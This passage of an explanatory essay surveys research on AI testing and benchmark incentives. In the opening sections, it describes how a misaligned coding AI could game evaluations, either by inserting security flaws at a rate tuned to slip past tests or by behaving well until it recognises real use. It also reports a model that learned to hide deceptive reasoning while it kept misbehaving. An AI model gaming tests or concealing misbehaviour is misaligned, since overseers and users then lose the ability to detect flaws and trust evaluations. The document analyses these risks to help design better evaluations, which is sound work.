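*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens if the AI itself responds to the test. In its example, a company has an AI that writes code. There is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write code with security flaws once in use. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the AI only if it finds no flawed code. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

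If a misaligned AI wrote flawed code 1% of the time, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing every test, so a pass would be very reassuring. But suppose the AI chooses how often to write flawed code, can't tell tests from real use, and gains only from flaws in real use. It gains nothing if it never writes flawed code, and the company will catch it if it does so often, so its best plan is to write flawed code about 0.1% of the time.

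| How a misaligned AI behaves | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance that an AI that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes flawed code at a fixed rate of 1% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Chooses the best rate, but can't recognise a test | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50%, as before the tests |

In the middle row, a misaligned AI that passes later writes about ten pieces of flawed code. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, its chance of passing would still be about 37%, but it would write only about one flawed piece. In this case, more tests limit the damage without making the company more likely to catch the AI.

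Even that benefit disappears if real use often contains unmistakable clues that it isn't a test, such as an event no evaluator could stage. The AI can then behave well until it sees one, so it passes every test, however many the company runs, and still causes harm later. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that no number of tests will reveal a kind of harm the evaluator can't recognise.

Any system that behaves as if it were strategic can mislead an evaluator, so the AI doesn't need to have conscious intentions. For example, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and some weeds have evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled out the ones that didn't.

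Fines and lost sales fall on the developer, so they can change the AI's behaviour only if the developer trains the AI differently in response. The online essay *The Argument* maintains that the evaluator's real opponent is usually whatever shaped the AI, such as the company or the training process. On that view, incentives for developers still target roughly the right party. But a developer can train away only the behaviour it detects. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI reasoning model that was penalised in training for showing deceptive reasoning, and eventually learned to hide the reasoning while it continued to misbehave.

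A penalty for every case of visible cheating could therefore give developers cleaner test records without making their models more honest. METR similarly says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Punishing developers for concealing their models' cheating, but not for finding and reporting it, would avoid some of this problem.

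### A simulation of the wider market

Dave and colleagues built a simulation that relaxes several of the simple models' assumptions at once. Six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer's AI model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, and developers have to infer the weights from their scores. Language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors in one version, and fixed rules determine them in the other.

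The researchers measured the gap between each benchmark's published scores and how well the models served the customers whose needs were closest to what it tested. They compared this gap when every benchmark published its questions and weights with the gap when every benchmark kept them private. In ten runs with language models, privacy on average narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 runs with fixed rules, privacy narrowed the gap on nine.

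The gap can widen because the private questions test a slightly different mix of abilities. To simplify the clinical example, suppose a model scores 70 in reasoning and 50 in medical knowledge. It would score 57 on a public test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, and 60 on a private version that weights them equally, although the model is no more useful to doctors.

When Dave and colleagues gave the private questions the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared. Their result therefore applies to private tests that measure something slightly different from the public ones, and doesn't show that secrecy itself widens the gap. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from developers changing how they trained their models, so the simulation is weak evidence about how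 developers respond to private tests.

Many of its settings are also the researchers' own choices, and they rate how well supported each assumption is. They based the three-month delay in publishing private scores on real release dates, but they set by hand both the benchmarks' ability weights and the differences between the private and public versions. When they changed the starting set of benchmarks to include one on specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they counted only customers who cared mainly about safety, the direction changed for four of the 13 benchmarks.

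In a smaller experiment, the evaluator sold developers extra submissions and early access to new benchmarks. The gap widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both runs with language models. The market became less concentrated in those runs but more concentrated with fixed rules. Two runs are too few to settle either effect, and Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not forecasts.

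### What simple models are good for

Kovařík and colleagues defend simple models by arguing that unrealistic assumptions are easier to notice when they are stated explicitly. They also warn against mistaking a result about the model for a result about the world. For example, a company cannot make the harm as small as it likes by running enough tests if the AI can sometimes recognise real use, though their coding example might suggest otherwise.

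A simple model can also show why two plausible arguments lead to opposite conclusions. For example, the arguments for and against adding noise mostly apply to readers who face different kinds of decision. A buyer can tell which kind it faces without measuring anyone's ability to game a benchmark. It should be much more cautious about using a figure such as 0.682, which depends on variances that nobody has estimated for AI developers.

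Larger simulations are useful when several forces interact, but they can make it hard to tell which setting produced the result. Dave and colleagues found that they could explain most of their simulation's results with a short formula, in which the change in a score equals the model's abilities multiplied by the change in the benchmark's weights. They still needed the simulation to find out which abilities developers would build up. The formula gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks when applied to the models' starting abilities.

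### What researchers have tested on real developers

Researchers have found real developers using some of the methods that the models describe, such as privately testing many variants. The evidence on the remedies comes mostly from studies in which researchers supplied the developers' behavior themselves. Gordienko and colleagues used real scores but hypothetical manipulation. Truong and colleagues simulated a developer facing random hidden tasks, and Chen and colleagues themselves trained the models for their test of equal preparation.

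No published experiment appears to have randomly varied noise, secrecy or disclosure rules and measured how AI companies changed their training. Dave and colleagues explain that this is difficult because outsiders can't observe a model's true ability or how a developer divides its research budget, and because no natural experiment has changed a benchmark's privacy while keeping everything else the same. An evaluator could run a limited version of the experiment by publishing a randomly chosen half of a new benchmark's tasks and comparing developers' later progress on the two halves. Faster progress on the public half would show that publication had inflated its scores, but not whether developers had intended this.
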